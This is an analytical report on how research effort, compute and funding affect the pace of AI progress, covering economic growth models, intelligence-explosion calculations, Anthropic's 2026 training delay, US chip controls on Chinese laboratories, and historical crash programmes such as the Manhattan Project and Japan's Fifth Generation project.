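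The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research as many tasks, some done by people and some by machines. In his main example, progress depends on the harmonic average of the tasks' results (an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 0.5), so the weakest results count most. If machines account for a third of research spending, making them infinitely good at their current tasks would make progress only 2.25 times as fast, because people would still have to do the rest. If AI could improve only half of the machines' tasks, with the other half done by equipment such as microscopes and particle accelerators, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

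Jones supports the harmonic average with one of his earlier studies, which found bottlenecks of about this strength in the typical scientific or technical field. However, that study compared people, not machines. He also notes that computers now do in a minute statistical work that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet the understanding of economics has not advanced nearly as fast.

Doubling the whole research budget doubles the rate of progress in Jones's model, because the money can buy more of every input. The bottleneck appears when one input improves and the others stay the same. GATE's estimate of the effect of more money is much lower because Epoch AI assumed that researchers hinder each other and that funding increases their number slowly. Jones's model includes neither effect.

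In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a September 2026 paper written partly by researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, Chan, Winter and colleagues argue that all estimates based on past data share another problem. Research effort and compute grew together, so an estimate that credits researchers with all the progress in methods may include gains that came only from having more compute. If methods improve threefold a year while the number of researchers grows by 20 per cent, dividing the growth rates gives an r of 6. But if rising compute caused half of the growth in methods, the true figure is 3, and the two growth rates alone can't show which is right. Chan and colleagues conclude that r would be lower if compute stopped growing or grew slowly. They also list reasons it could be higher, including that most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main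 training run.

### What AI researchers think

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked AI researchers a related question for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024): how much less progress would AI have made over the past decade if only half as much of a given input had been available? The five inputs were researcher effort, the fall in the cost of computing, work on training data, funding, and progress in algorithms. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress the most, and that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least. They considered all five important, but individual answers varied widely.

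The survey is weak evidence that compute matters more than people. Far more respondents than Grace and colleagues expected answered 0 per cent (no difference) or 100 per cent (no progress at all), which suggested that some had misunderstood the question. The comparison was also unequal, because the wording for computing described costs falling about half as far on a logarithmic scale. If hardware becomes 1.35 times as cost-effective every year, it improves twentyfold in a decade, and half of that on a logarithmic scale is about 4.5-fold. Respondents who took the wording literally were therefore comparing 4.5 times less computing per dollar by the end of the decade with half as many researchers. Progress in algorithms is also largely a result of researcher effort, so it is not really a separate input.

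### When AI systems do the research

Leitl's main objection in 2000 was that nobody could train competent people fast enough. AI systems that can do research would weaken this objection, because a laboratory can run as many copies of a trained model as its computing power allows. Money would then buy research labour almost directly. In GATE's terms, the factor of 0.35 between money and labour would rise towards 1, and doubling the budget would speed up progress by as much as 32 per cent, rather than 10 per cent.

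AI has already begun to add to research effort. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of research and development work that Anthropic's AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands it employs now. At λ = 0.4, a thousandfold increase in researchers would make progress about sixteen times as fast, provided that compute did not hold it back and the formula still worked at that scale, though economists have mostly tested the formula on growth of a few per cent a year.

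*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, sets out the case that progress would then keep accelerating, even with no new hardware. Its example starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers make the software twice as efficient, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the pair finish in a month and a half, and each later doubling is quicker still. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and progress slows down. Progress therefore speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before (r above 1) and slows down if it takes more (r below 1).

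Forethought first put r at roughly 1 to 4. It started from Erdil and colleagues' estimates for computer vision and other software, and raised them because they leave out new capabilities and some other kinds of improvement. It then lowered its guess to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had growing amounts of compute and the AI systems doing this research would not. Progress would speed up if r were above 1 and slow down if it were below 1, so the range allows for either. Forethought calculated that even at r = 0.7, software could improve about thirtyfold in the first year if the first doubling took a month.

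Chan and colleagues did a similar calculation with estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, although the plausible range extended below 1 in two of the three fields. They used the average exponents, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and a first doubling of 4.5 months. On these figures, progress becomes ten times as fast in about a year and a half. The result depends on the difference between the exponents as well as on r, because each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the previous one.

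| Source of the exponents | λ | β | r | Each doubling takes | Progress is ten times as fast after | Improvement in methods by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% as long | 17 months | about 360-fold |
| GATE (labour) | 0.40 | 0.32 | 1.25 | 95% as long | 6 years | about 3 × 10^12-fold |
| Stockfish | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 106% as long | never | – |

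GATE's exponents give an r only slightly lower than Chan and colleagues' average, but the acceleration is much slower. GATE's acceleration would also reach its limit first, because the model allows software to improve by a hundred-millionfold at most. The rapid explosion in Chan and colleagues' calculation needs a λ well above 1, which means that adding researchers makes each of them more productive.

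The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that compute may limit progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish the compute that runs the AI researchers from the compute that runs their experiments. With a fixed number of chips, using more for one leaves less for the other. Forethought replies that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and that millions of careful AI researchers could choose experiments well, catch mistakes beforehand and learn more from small tests.

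Better software lets researchers run more experiments on the same hardware only if the experiments can stay the same size. If researchers must test near the scale of the latest model, and better software makes that model effectively larger, they can run no more tests than before. Whitfill and Wu's estimate near zero describes this case. In that case, progress could accelerate without new hardware only if ideas became easier to find as methods improved. They find that fairly implausible, since human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

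Training also takes time. A large run can last three months or more, and the new AI systems can't start doing research until it finishes. Forethought expects laboratories to use part of each efficiency gain to shorten runs. For example, if training becomes thirty times as efficient, a laboratory could finish in a third of the time and still train a model with ten times the effective compute. It could also improve existing models without retraining them from scratch. Chan and colleagues mention similar workarounds but say it is unclear how much they can help.

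Some research tasks may remain beyond AI for years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes AI that gets more research out of each chip from AI that takes over tasks only people could do. In Jones's main example, automating a quarter of human research tasks makes progress at most four times as fast, even if the machines are infinitely good at them. Automating 90 per cent raises the limit to 225 times. Jones thinks software design could gain enormously, because nearly all of it is thinking. AI research is partly software design but also depends on experiments.

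The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed were divided over the argument that AI doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. The median respondent gave it about an even chance of being broadly correct, as in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

Much of such an explosion would come too late to affect when human-level AI arrives, because AI that can do all AI research is close to human level. But partial automation of research can bring the date forward. It also strengthens the case for donors to fund compute rather than salaries. If AI systems do a growing share of the research and their experiments run on the same chips as they do, extra compute allows both more AI systems doing research and more experiments, while extra salaries pay for a shrinking share of the work.

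## What do slowdowns and pauses show about the effect of effort?

If more effort brings human-level AI sooner, less effort should bring it later. AI companies held back some of their own work in 2026, so there are now a few cases to examine. How much time they lose depends on what they stop doing. In the earlier example, a hundred researchers work on a project that takes 4,000 researcher-years. If everyone stops for a year, it finishes a year late. If half of them leave for good at the start, it finishes forty years late. But if they put off one task for a year and do other tasks first, it may still finish on time, because they have only reordered the work.

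A company can also finish a model and delay only its release. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that this had probably lost the company much of its lead of several months. The company's own researchers can go on using an unreleased model, so such a delay need not slow research. Limits on internal use are more likely to slow it. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had also delayed full internal use of a model while it strengthened its monitoring.

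### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of data. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the decision. According to *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026), Anthropic had already moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work, and more than a hundred other employees were following. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected it to make up some, but by no means all, of the delay.

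The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate how much postponing the run would delay dangerous capabilities. The median delay was two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The estimate assumes that other research continues and leaves out the effect of transferring staff.

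The number is so small partly because of how the model measures capability. According to *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the standard version multiplies all the compute the developer has spent on training so far by the efficiency of its current methods. Six weeks without a large training run leaves total compute slightly lower than it would have been, while efficiency keeps improving because experiments continue.

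A rough calculation, which is not Lifland's own, gives a similar result. If total training compute grows fourfold and methods improve threefold each year, six weeks without any training leaves total compute about 15 per cent lower than it would have been. The missing amount stays the same while the total grows, so eighteen months later the shortfall is under 2 per cent, or less than three days of progress.

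The LessWrong post argues that this way of counting understates slowdowns because it applies each new method to all past training, as if a discovery made today improved runs that ended years ago. But a developer has to use more compute to benefit from a new method, and some improvements require starting a model from scratch.

Anthropic's next model itself is probably delayed by more than three days. If its pretraining takes 90 days, then at the same growth rates, starting six weeks later gives the company about a third more effective compute per day. It could do the same training in 68 days and finish about 20 days late. Even this estimate assumes that new chips kept arriving and that researchers had the better methods ready to use.

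Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. Lifland expects this to matter more than the postponed run, if the company keeps it up, because each model helps build the next and the wait recurs with each one. In the forecasting model, the wait delays full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. That estimate assumes the longer wait began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, and Lifland stresses that it is very uncertain.

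### Why a late start costs less than its full length

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models what happens when a laboratory postpones all its capability research. The model covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, a laboratory working at full speed puts half its compute into capability research and gets through this period in 18 months. Its total compute doubles every six months.

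A laboratory that starts a year late therefore has four times as much compute at each stage. It can follow the same research path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, because an eighth of four units equals half of one. It still reaches every milestone exactly a year late, but the rest of its compute is free for other work, which in Gan's paper is mostly safety research. In general, a laboratory that starts τ years late needs only 4^(−τ) times the original share.

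If it puts half its compute into capability research after all, it does catch up in part. How far depends on how research responds to compute. In Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quadrupling research compute doubles the pace at any given level of capability, an elasticity of 0.5 and not far from the 0.4 that chess programs suggest for research effort. If x is the share of compute spent on capability research and T the time needed in months, then

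2^(T/12) = 1 + √(0.5/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1).

Gan calculated the 22.1 and 30 months in the table below. The other figures apply the same equations.

| Capability research | Time to the end of the period | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Half of compute throughout | 18 months | – |
| A quarter of compute throughout | 22.1 months | 4.1 months |
| An eighth of compute throughout | 26.6 months | 8.6 months |
| None for six weeks, then half | 18.5 months | 0.5 months |
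| None for a year, then half | 23.2 months | 5.2 months |
| None for a year, then an eighth | 30 months | 12 months |

Halving the research share delays the end by less than a quarter because the slower laboratory does its later work with more compute. Gan's second paper also discusses a common rule for three competing laboratories that would extend the time from 18 months to 69. By the equation above, the laboratories would have to cut their research share from 50 per cent to about 0.06 per cent to cause that delay.

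An early pause causes less delay than a late one. A six-week halt just before the end delays the finish by the full six weeks, but the same halt at the start delays it by about two weeks, because the laboratory loses six weeks of research when it has the least compute.

These results depend on assumptions, and Gan calls the numbers illustrative. The elasticity of 0.5 is assumed, not estimated. The 18 months comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which gave it as an example and stressed how uncertain it was. The laboratory in Gan's model also keeps acquiring chips at the same rate whatever it does, though a real one that fell behind might lose the customers who pay for them. On the other hand, the modelled laboratory learns nothing from rivals, while a real one could copy methods they had already proved and would catch up faster.

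Growing compute does most of the work in these examples. The LessWrong post considers a laboratory whose compute for research and training falls to a tenth and then stays there, and compares it with one whose compute stops growing but isn't cut. The first takes about six times as long to get from one milestone to the next, with an 80 per cent range of 3.5 to 8. If less compute for experiments makes research on methods ρ times slower at first, the post's reasoning gives an overall slowdown of

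N = (ρ × 10^β)^(1/(1 + β)),

with β as in the growth formula for methods. If ideas get harder to find very quickly, the laboratory cannot make up for missing compute with better methods, and N approaches 10. If they don't get harder at all, N is just ρ. The exponents from the chess data give about 3.9, near the bottom of the post's range. Its own estimate relies partly on asking AI researchers how much experiments depend on compute, which is not strong evidence.

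The same tenfold cut delays progress much less if compute starts growing again, since fourfold annual growth makes it up in twenty months. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* similarly argues that progress speeds up after a legal restriction on training compute only if the restriction ends suddenly and developers can largely return to where they would have been. They can buy chips quickly if factories kept producing them, but they may still have to work through the sequence of trial runs they missed.

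### What happens if compute grows more slowly

A pause delays progress by a fixed amount, while slower growth in inputs adds to the delay every year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in compute would affect time horizons, a measure from the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

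In the model, time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of methods, and methods improve as laboratories use more compute for experiments. In the long run, the growth rates of both methods and the time horizon are proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute doubles every year instead of quadrupling, the time horizon takes fourteen months to double instead of seven.

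Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. With these forecasts, they project that AI that can complete one-month tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that can complete them 80 per cent of the time arrives seven years later than on the old trend. The second delay is longer because the higher standard takes longer to reach, so more of the progress towards it happens after growth in compute has slowed.

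One test of part of the model compared different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the methods are nearly the same and only the compute varies. A single relationship between compute and time horizon explained about 91 per cent of the variation within the families, or 95 per cent after correcting for how efficiently each language model had used its compute. The relationship levelled off somewhat at the top, and most of the time horizons were inferred from other benchmarks. The test supports the first step, from compute to capability, but it can't show that methods would improve more slowly with less compute, because methods barely change within a family.

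The second step is weaker. Whitfill and colleagues assume that a shortage of researchers, human or AI, never limits progress. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected that limits on compute would slow the growth of time horizons only somewhat, because companies would invest more in better methods. Recent evidence also suggests that labour matters. According to TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR has since estimated that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that research done by AI probably explains most of the acceleration. If so, slower growth in compute would delay progress less than the forecast implies, at least while there is enough compute to run both the AI researchers and their experiments.

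Compute growth may well slow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued that investors facing uncertain returns would raise spending in steps and wait for results, and that larger projects would take longer to build. The largest training runs have so far stayed close to the old trend, so these long delays are still a forecast.

### US chip controls and Chinese laboratories

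The closest thing to a large cut in inputs is the US export controls that keep Chinese AI companies from freely buying the most advanced chips. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that the leading US laboratories have about 16 times the computing power of the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Yet Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trail the best US models by only about seven months on average.

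The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated from past trends that a 16-fold advantage in compute should give a lead of about 13 months. The time-gained formula gives almost the same answer, 1.1 years (ln 16 / ln 12), with effective compute growing twelvefold a year. So Chinese companies are about six months closer to the leaders than one would expect from their compute.

The think tank attributes that difference to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. ChinaTalk adds that companies a few months behind can also copy methods that others have paid to test, and buy specialised training data at a fraction of the original price. The seven-month figure is a measurement, but the 13-month figure and the share due to distillation are estimates, based partly on a few experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The measurement uses public release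 dates, and ChinaTalk would add about two months to it because US companies keep their best models to themselves for longer.

The pace at which Chinese companies release models reveals little about the effect of the controls. ChinaTalk cites evidence that they tend to rush models out, and a company short of chips can keep releasing models steadily by testing less or improving each one less. The gap in capability is more informative, but the controls are not its only cause. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Some of them could not have afforded as many chips as their US rivals even without the controls.

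Cutting the whole world's compute by a factor of 16 would delay AI by more than seven months. Chinese companies can follow US ones because the US companies have already spent the money. If everyone had a sixteenth of the compute, there would be no leader to copy, and methods would probably also improve more slowly, so the delay would be more than 13 months.

### Why nobody has run a clean experiment

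Measuring the effect of effort directly would require taking two similar groups of laboratories, cutting the inputs of one group at random, and preventing the groups from learning from each other. In practice, companies choose when to pause and what work to continue, and outsiders often can't check the original schedule. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the November start date or will see pretraining begin. The company's share prospectus of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, so the schedule probably did change, but only Anthropic knows by how much.

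Even with the dates, a delay of two or three days would be too small to detect, because METR's estimate that progress has doubled has a range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Over six weeks, that is anywhere from 55 to 126 days of progress at the old rate.

One company's pause is also weak evidence about when the first human-level AI will arrive, because its rivals keep working. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay because the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. If the second company is three months behind and doesn't depend on the leader's results, a pause by the leader, however long, can delay the first human-level AI by about three months at most.

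New barriers to distillation may provide a better test. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to block users who collect outputs for training. ChinaTalk reports early evidence from Anthropic that this has cut the data these users obtain by 90 to 99 per cent. If the gap between US and Chinese models grows towards 13 months, that will support the view that copying had made up for missing compute. But Chinese companies may lose access to rented chips abroad at about the same time, which would make it hard to tell the two causes apart.

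## What have large funding programmes achieved, in AI and elsewhere?

When Poley proposed a ten-year AI project in 2000, he had the Apollo Moon programme in mind. Apollo and the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, are the usual examples of a crash programme, a large effort to reach one technical goal quickly. In the 1980s Japan and the United States also funded ten-year AI programmes, with much poorer results. These AI programmes started with far less knowledge of how to reach their goal, but also had far less money.

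### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

President Roosevelt tentatively approved work on an atomic bomb in January 1942, and the first test took place in July 1945. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), the project cost $2.2 billion over five financial years, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars. Congress agreed to fund Apollo in 1961, and astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969. Apollo cost $98 billion in 2008 dollars over fourteen years. At its peak, each programme took 0.4 per cent of US national income. Berg and Ho used 0.8 per cent for Apollo, perhaps because they counted all of NASA's spending.

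Physicists understood the principle of the atomic bomb before the Manhattan Project began. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and by 1940 physicists in Britain had calculated that a few kilograms of the right kind of uranium might be enough for an explosion. But nobody knew the best way to produce the material. Scherer recounts in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011) that the US authorities backed five methods at once, and that opinions about which was best changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Separation by centrifuge was among the favourites in December 1941, but the project cancelled its centrifuge plant eleven months later. Backing several methods meant the planners didn't have to pick the best one in advance.

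The Manhattan Project's planners still underestimated its cost. The original estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, a fifteenth of the final cost. Scherer gives a higher early figure of about $100 million for each of the five methods, but even that total was less than a quarter of the final cost. The planners knew from the physics that a bomb was possible, but not how much work it would take. They could cover the extra cost because congressional leaders had given the War Department effectively unlimited funding.

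A commentator's blog post, *Could a new “Manhattan Project” produce radically new energy sources?* (Fabius Maximus, 2010), describes both programmes as narrow engineering projects whose science was already well developed. That is broadly right for Apollo. The physics of the journey was centuries old, and engineers were already developing the engine that later powered the Saturn V. They had not yet decided whether to land the whole spacecraft or send down a small lander from lunar orbit, but they could calculate what each option required.

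NASA's current Moon programme, Artemis, is the closest there is to an Apollo with less funding. *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026) puts Apollo's cost up to the first landing at about $290 billion in 2025 dollars, against roughly $105 billion projected for Artemis. This Apollo figure is well above the Congressional Research Service's, probably because it adjusts for inflation differently and counts more of the supporting work. Artemis began in December 2017 and has already taken longer than Apollo took to reach the Moon's surface. This fits the view that more funding speeds up a project, although Artemis has somewhat different aims and its engineers started with better technology and Apollo's experience.

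US energy research shows that a large budget is not enough to ensure impressive results. The government spent $118 billion in 2008 dollars over 35 years, more than Apollo cost, but most observers consider the results less impressive. Between 1975 and 1980 it spent about as much per year as Apollo had. But energy researchers had to find sources that were cheap, clean and varied, and these aims sometimes conflicted. They also needed customers for what they developed, and the government's synthetic fuel programme closed in 1986, partly because oil prices had fallen. Human-level AI is also a loosely defined goal, but it would have no trouble finding customers.

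### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project to overtake the US computer industry. Its engineers planned to build computers with many processors that would reason by formal logic and work out what a user wanted. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost at ¥54 billion, about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers, not counting subcontractors. *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* (Uchida, 1994) lists 90 people at the project's institute in the 1991 financial year and another 500 at subcontracting companies.

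Engineers on Japan's Fifth Generation project built working computers with about a thousand processors. Some programs ran almost a thousand times as fast on them as on a single processor, and one program proved results in algebra that had been open. But a ministry committee found the technology too far from the market's needs for companies to sell it within a few years. In June 1992, the *New York Times* reported that the project had missed many of its goals and that the computer industry had moved in another direction (reprinted in Watkins, *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*).

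Ordinary computers had also become much faster. According to *Fifth Generation Computer*, an online encyclopedia article, a typical workstation could perform about 100,000 logical inferences per second when the project began. By late 1993, the institute's own language ran at 3.7 million per second on a standard commercial processor.

Some evaluators thought critics were judging the project by the wrong standard. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that the project was basic research and was never meant to make Japanese industry more competitive. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, thought its economic impact was "probably close to zero" at the time but might eventually be enormous. That has not happened so far, since today's leading AI systems are neural networks that learn from data rather than programs built on formal logic.

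In *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, the computer scientist David Warren credits the project with a major scientific impact but criticises its rigid schedule. He thought fixed phases, milestones and hardware deliverables suited industrial development better than ten years of basic research. The project's own *R&D History of the FGCS Project* says that the managers planned each of the three stages in detail only after seeing the results of the one before. This let them adjust the work, but they stayed with logic programming to the end.

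### Strategic Computing

The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, started its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, partly in response to Japan. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) puts its cost over ten years at just over $1 billion. DARPA wanted to develop chips, computers and AI software together to produce machines that ran ten billion instructions per second and could see, hear, speak and think like a person. According to *Computer technology*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the programme included robotic vehicles for the Army, battle management software for the Navy, and a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force.

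The initiative's speech recognition and language programs met or exceeded their 1983 goals, and the Navy received two useful planning systems. Supporters said that a logistics program used in the 1991 Gulf War had repaid everything DARPA spent on AI during the initiative. But DARPA cancelled the Army's vehicle and the pilot's associate before either could do what was planned. The initiative produced no general machine intelligence, and its biggest disappointments included computer vision and expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists.

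Roland and Shiman blame a failure to connect the programme's parts. Managers changed repeatedly and tried at least eight ways of coordinating the work. The vehicle needed computer vision that didn't yet exist, and expert systems could not exploit the faster computers. The historians conclude that at such an early stage it is better to fund a broad range of capabilities and leave others to combine them. Their account is critical of DARPA, which commissioned it but later withdrew the funding, and they never got full access to the agency's records.

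Both AI programmes spent far less than Apollo. Strategic Computing cost about $100 million a year, or roughly 0.002 per cent of US national income. The Manhattan Project's share at its peak was about 200 times larger. The Fifth Generation project took an even smaller share of Japan's national income than Strategic Computing did of the US's. We therefore can't infer from their failure what a national effort on the scale of Apollo would have achieved.

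### Did they fail for lack of computing power?

Defenders of these programmes often argue that their computers were hopelessly slow. A comparison with GPT-4 supports this. At Strategic Computing's target speed of ten billion instructions per second, the calculations used to train GPT-4 would take about 67 million years. DARPA later hoped for a machine a hundred times faster by 1996, which would need about 670,000 years. Finishing in 100 days would take 2.4 million of these faster machines. More efficient methods might have needed far less computation, but nobody had them.

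Yet Roland and Shiman describe software as the weak link, because computer speeds rose much faster than AI researchers could find uses for them. One product of the programme was the Connection Machine, the parallel computer from which Moravec got so little benefit in 1992. Expert systems depended on handwritten rules, which faster processors couldn't supply. Neural networks attracted some interest within the programme in the late 1980s, but it faded before the programme ended.

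So the AI of the 1980s lacked both the computing power and the methods to use it. This makes the two programmes poor evidence against spending on AI now, and it also weakens the case made in the 1990s for spending more then. A 2.4-million-fold shortfall in computing power is about 21 doublings, and a tenfold budget makes up for just over three of them.

### The funding cuts

In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council. He found that researchers had not delivered what they had promised, and doubted that methods which worked on small problems would work on large ones, because the number of possibilities to search grew too fast. The Council then cut its support, and significant AI research continued at only a few British universities. DARPA also cut its AI funding in the mid-1970s. Robert Kahn, who conceived the Strategic Computing programme,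 believed that these cuts had left talented computer researchers without money, and wanted the programme to rebuild the field.

Funding fell again in the late 1980s. Congress was trying to reduce the deficit, and because President Reagan protected his missile defence programme, more of the cuts fell on projects such as Strategic Computing. Jack Schwartz, the new director of DARPA's computing office, also withdrew support from expert systems because they were making too little progress. Companies that had sold expert systems lost business, as did the makers of specialised AI computers, whose customers could buy ordinary workstations instead.

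Nobody has measured how far either round of cuts delayed AI. At the elasticity of 0.4 used earlier, a field that loses half its researchers for ten years makes about three-quarters of the progress it otherwise would, so it falls about two and a half years behind. The delay would be longer if the people who left never came back, and shorter if progress depended mainly on faster computers or if the cuts mostly stopped work that would have contributed little. Much of the money withdrawn in the late 1980s had supported expert systems, which contributed little to today's models.

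### The price of finishing sooner

Economists who studied weapons development in the 1960s treated development time as something a project could shorten by spending more. Managers can assign more people, start one step before the previous one is complete, or try several approaches at once. Scherer retells Richard Nelson's example of designing a fighter aircraft. Building a prototype takes 20 months and costs $10 million. There is a 40 per cent chance that it reveals a good design, which needs another 20 months and $50 million. Otherwise the design needs 50 months and $100 million. The table gives the expected results, with the same arithmetic applied to three or more prototypes at once.

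| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| Up to three prototypes, one after another | $80 million | 65.7 months |
| One prototype | $90 million | 58.0 months |
| Two at once | $88 million | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | $91 million | 46.5 months |
| Five at once | $104 million | 42.3 months |
| Ten at once | $150 million | 40.2 months |

Going from one prototype to two saves seven months and also saves money, while going from five to ten saves two months and costs $46 million. No budget gets the time below 40 months, because even a good design must go through both steps.

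*Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (Scherer, 1966) describes the same trade-off in a more general form. Suppose there are ten approaches, each with a one-in-five chance of success and each taking a year. Trying all ten together takes one year. Trying them one at a time until one works takes about four and a half years on average, but costs less than half as much. Both plans have an 89 per cent chance of success.

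This calculation assumes that researchers can already list the approaches and that each has a reasonable chance. If each of the ten has a 1 per cent chance, trying them all at once has less than a 10 per cent chance of success. If the right approach isn't on the list, more money only makes the programme fail sooner. The Manhattan Project had a good list in 1942, but the AI programmes of the 1980s were missing today's methods, at least in a usable form.

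Evidence from real projects is limited, because companies rarely develop the same thing twice at different speeds. Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) studied 29 product innovations to find out what determines the cost of finishing sooner. David Teece's *Time-Cost Tradeoffs* (1977) examined 20 projects that set up factories abroad with US technology. Shortening a project by a given percentage raised costs more when the project was large or the technology had never been commercialised. A project to build human-level AI would be large and its technology new, though it would also be much less predictable than building a factory.

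General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, insisted that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. Scherer agrees that speeding up can save money on slow projects, which pay salaries and rent for longer than they need to, but not on those already moving efficiently.

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. New programmers need training from the people who are already busy, and larger teams spend more time coordinating. Suppose ten programmers have three months of work left, and five more join. If each newcomer needs two months of training and takes up half of one experienced colleague's time during it, the team still needs three months, plus any extra time spent on coordination. If there were twelve months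 of work left, the same five people would cut it to nine. Brooks's law is therefore a warning about adding people to projects near their deadlines, and is much less relevant to hiring for a research field with decades ahead of it.

### When is a problem ready for a crash programme?

In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) offer a general explanation of why some crash programmes work. They argue that even if the US government had spent 40 per cent of national income on the military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend the money on. By 1942 scientists had divided the problem into parts, such as enriching uranium and shaping explosives, that separate teams could work on at the same time. In Levin and Maas's terms, this gave the problem a larger "surface area". A field is on what they call the "runway" once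 its surface area is large enough for a huge budget to bring success within a few years.

In 2020 they thought that AI was probably still approaching the runway and needed more basic research. It might already have been on the runway, if larger versions of existing models were enough to reach human level. Or there might never be a runway, because a single cheap discovery could bring existing systems to human level. They thought this last case unlikely, partly because large engineering efforts had completed all the most comparable projects: the atomic bomb, the Moon landing, the Human Genome Project, a gravitational-wave detector and the Large Hadron Collider.

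But people remember the projects on that list because they all succeeded. The Federation of American Scientists similarly names Apollo, the Manhattan Project and the Human Genome Project as efforts with "both a clear what and a clear how". A fair test would also count programmes that had a clear plan and failed, and breakthroughs that needed no programme. Bowen points out in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no money while Strategic Computing was spending its billion dollars, although the Web ran on an internet that DARPA had helped fund.

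Hindsight also makes successful plans look clearer than they were. In 1942 the best way to make bomb material was still in doubt, and if all five methods had failed, historians might now describe the Manhattan Project as premature. The famous programmes with mature science were also the ones with enormous budgets, so we can't use them to separate the effect of knowledge from that of money. The most useful comparison would be a 1980s AI programme with Apollo's budget, but there wasn't one.

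No one can know when the bomb would have arrived without the Manhattan Project. Germany had the same basic physics, spent far less, and had not built a working reactor by the end of the war. That suggests the money mattered a great deal, but Germany had also driven out many of its best physicists and was under heavy bombing. Levin and Maas's argument about 1932, that a manager can't assign teams to problems nobody has identified, is more convincing because it doesn't depend on such comparisons.

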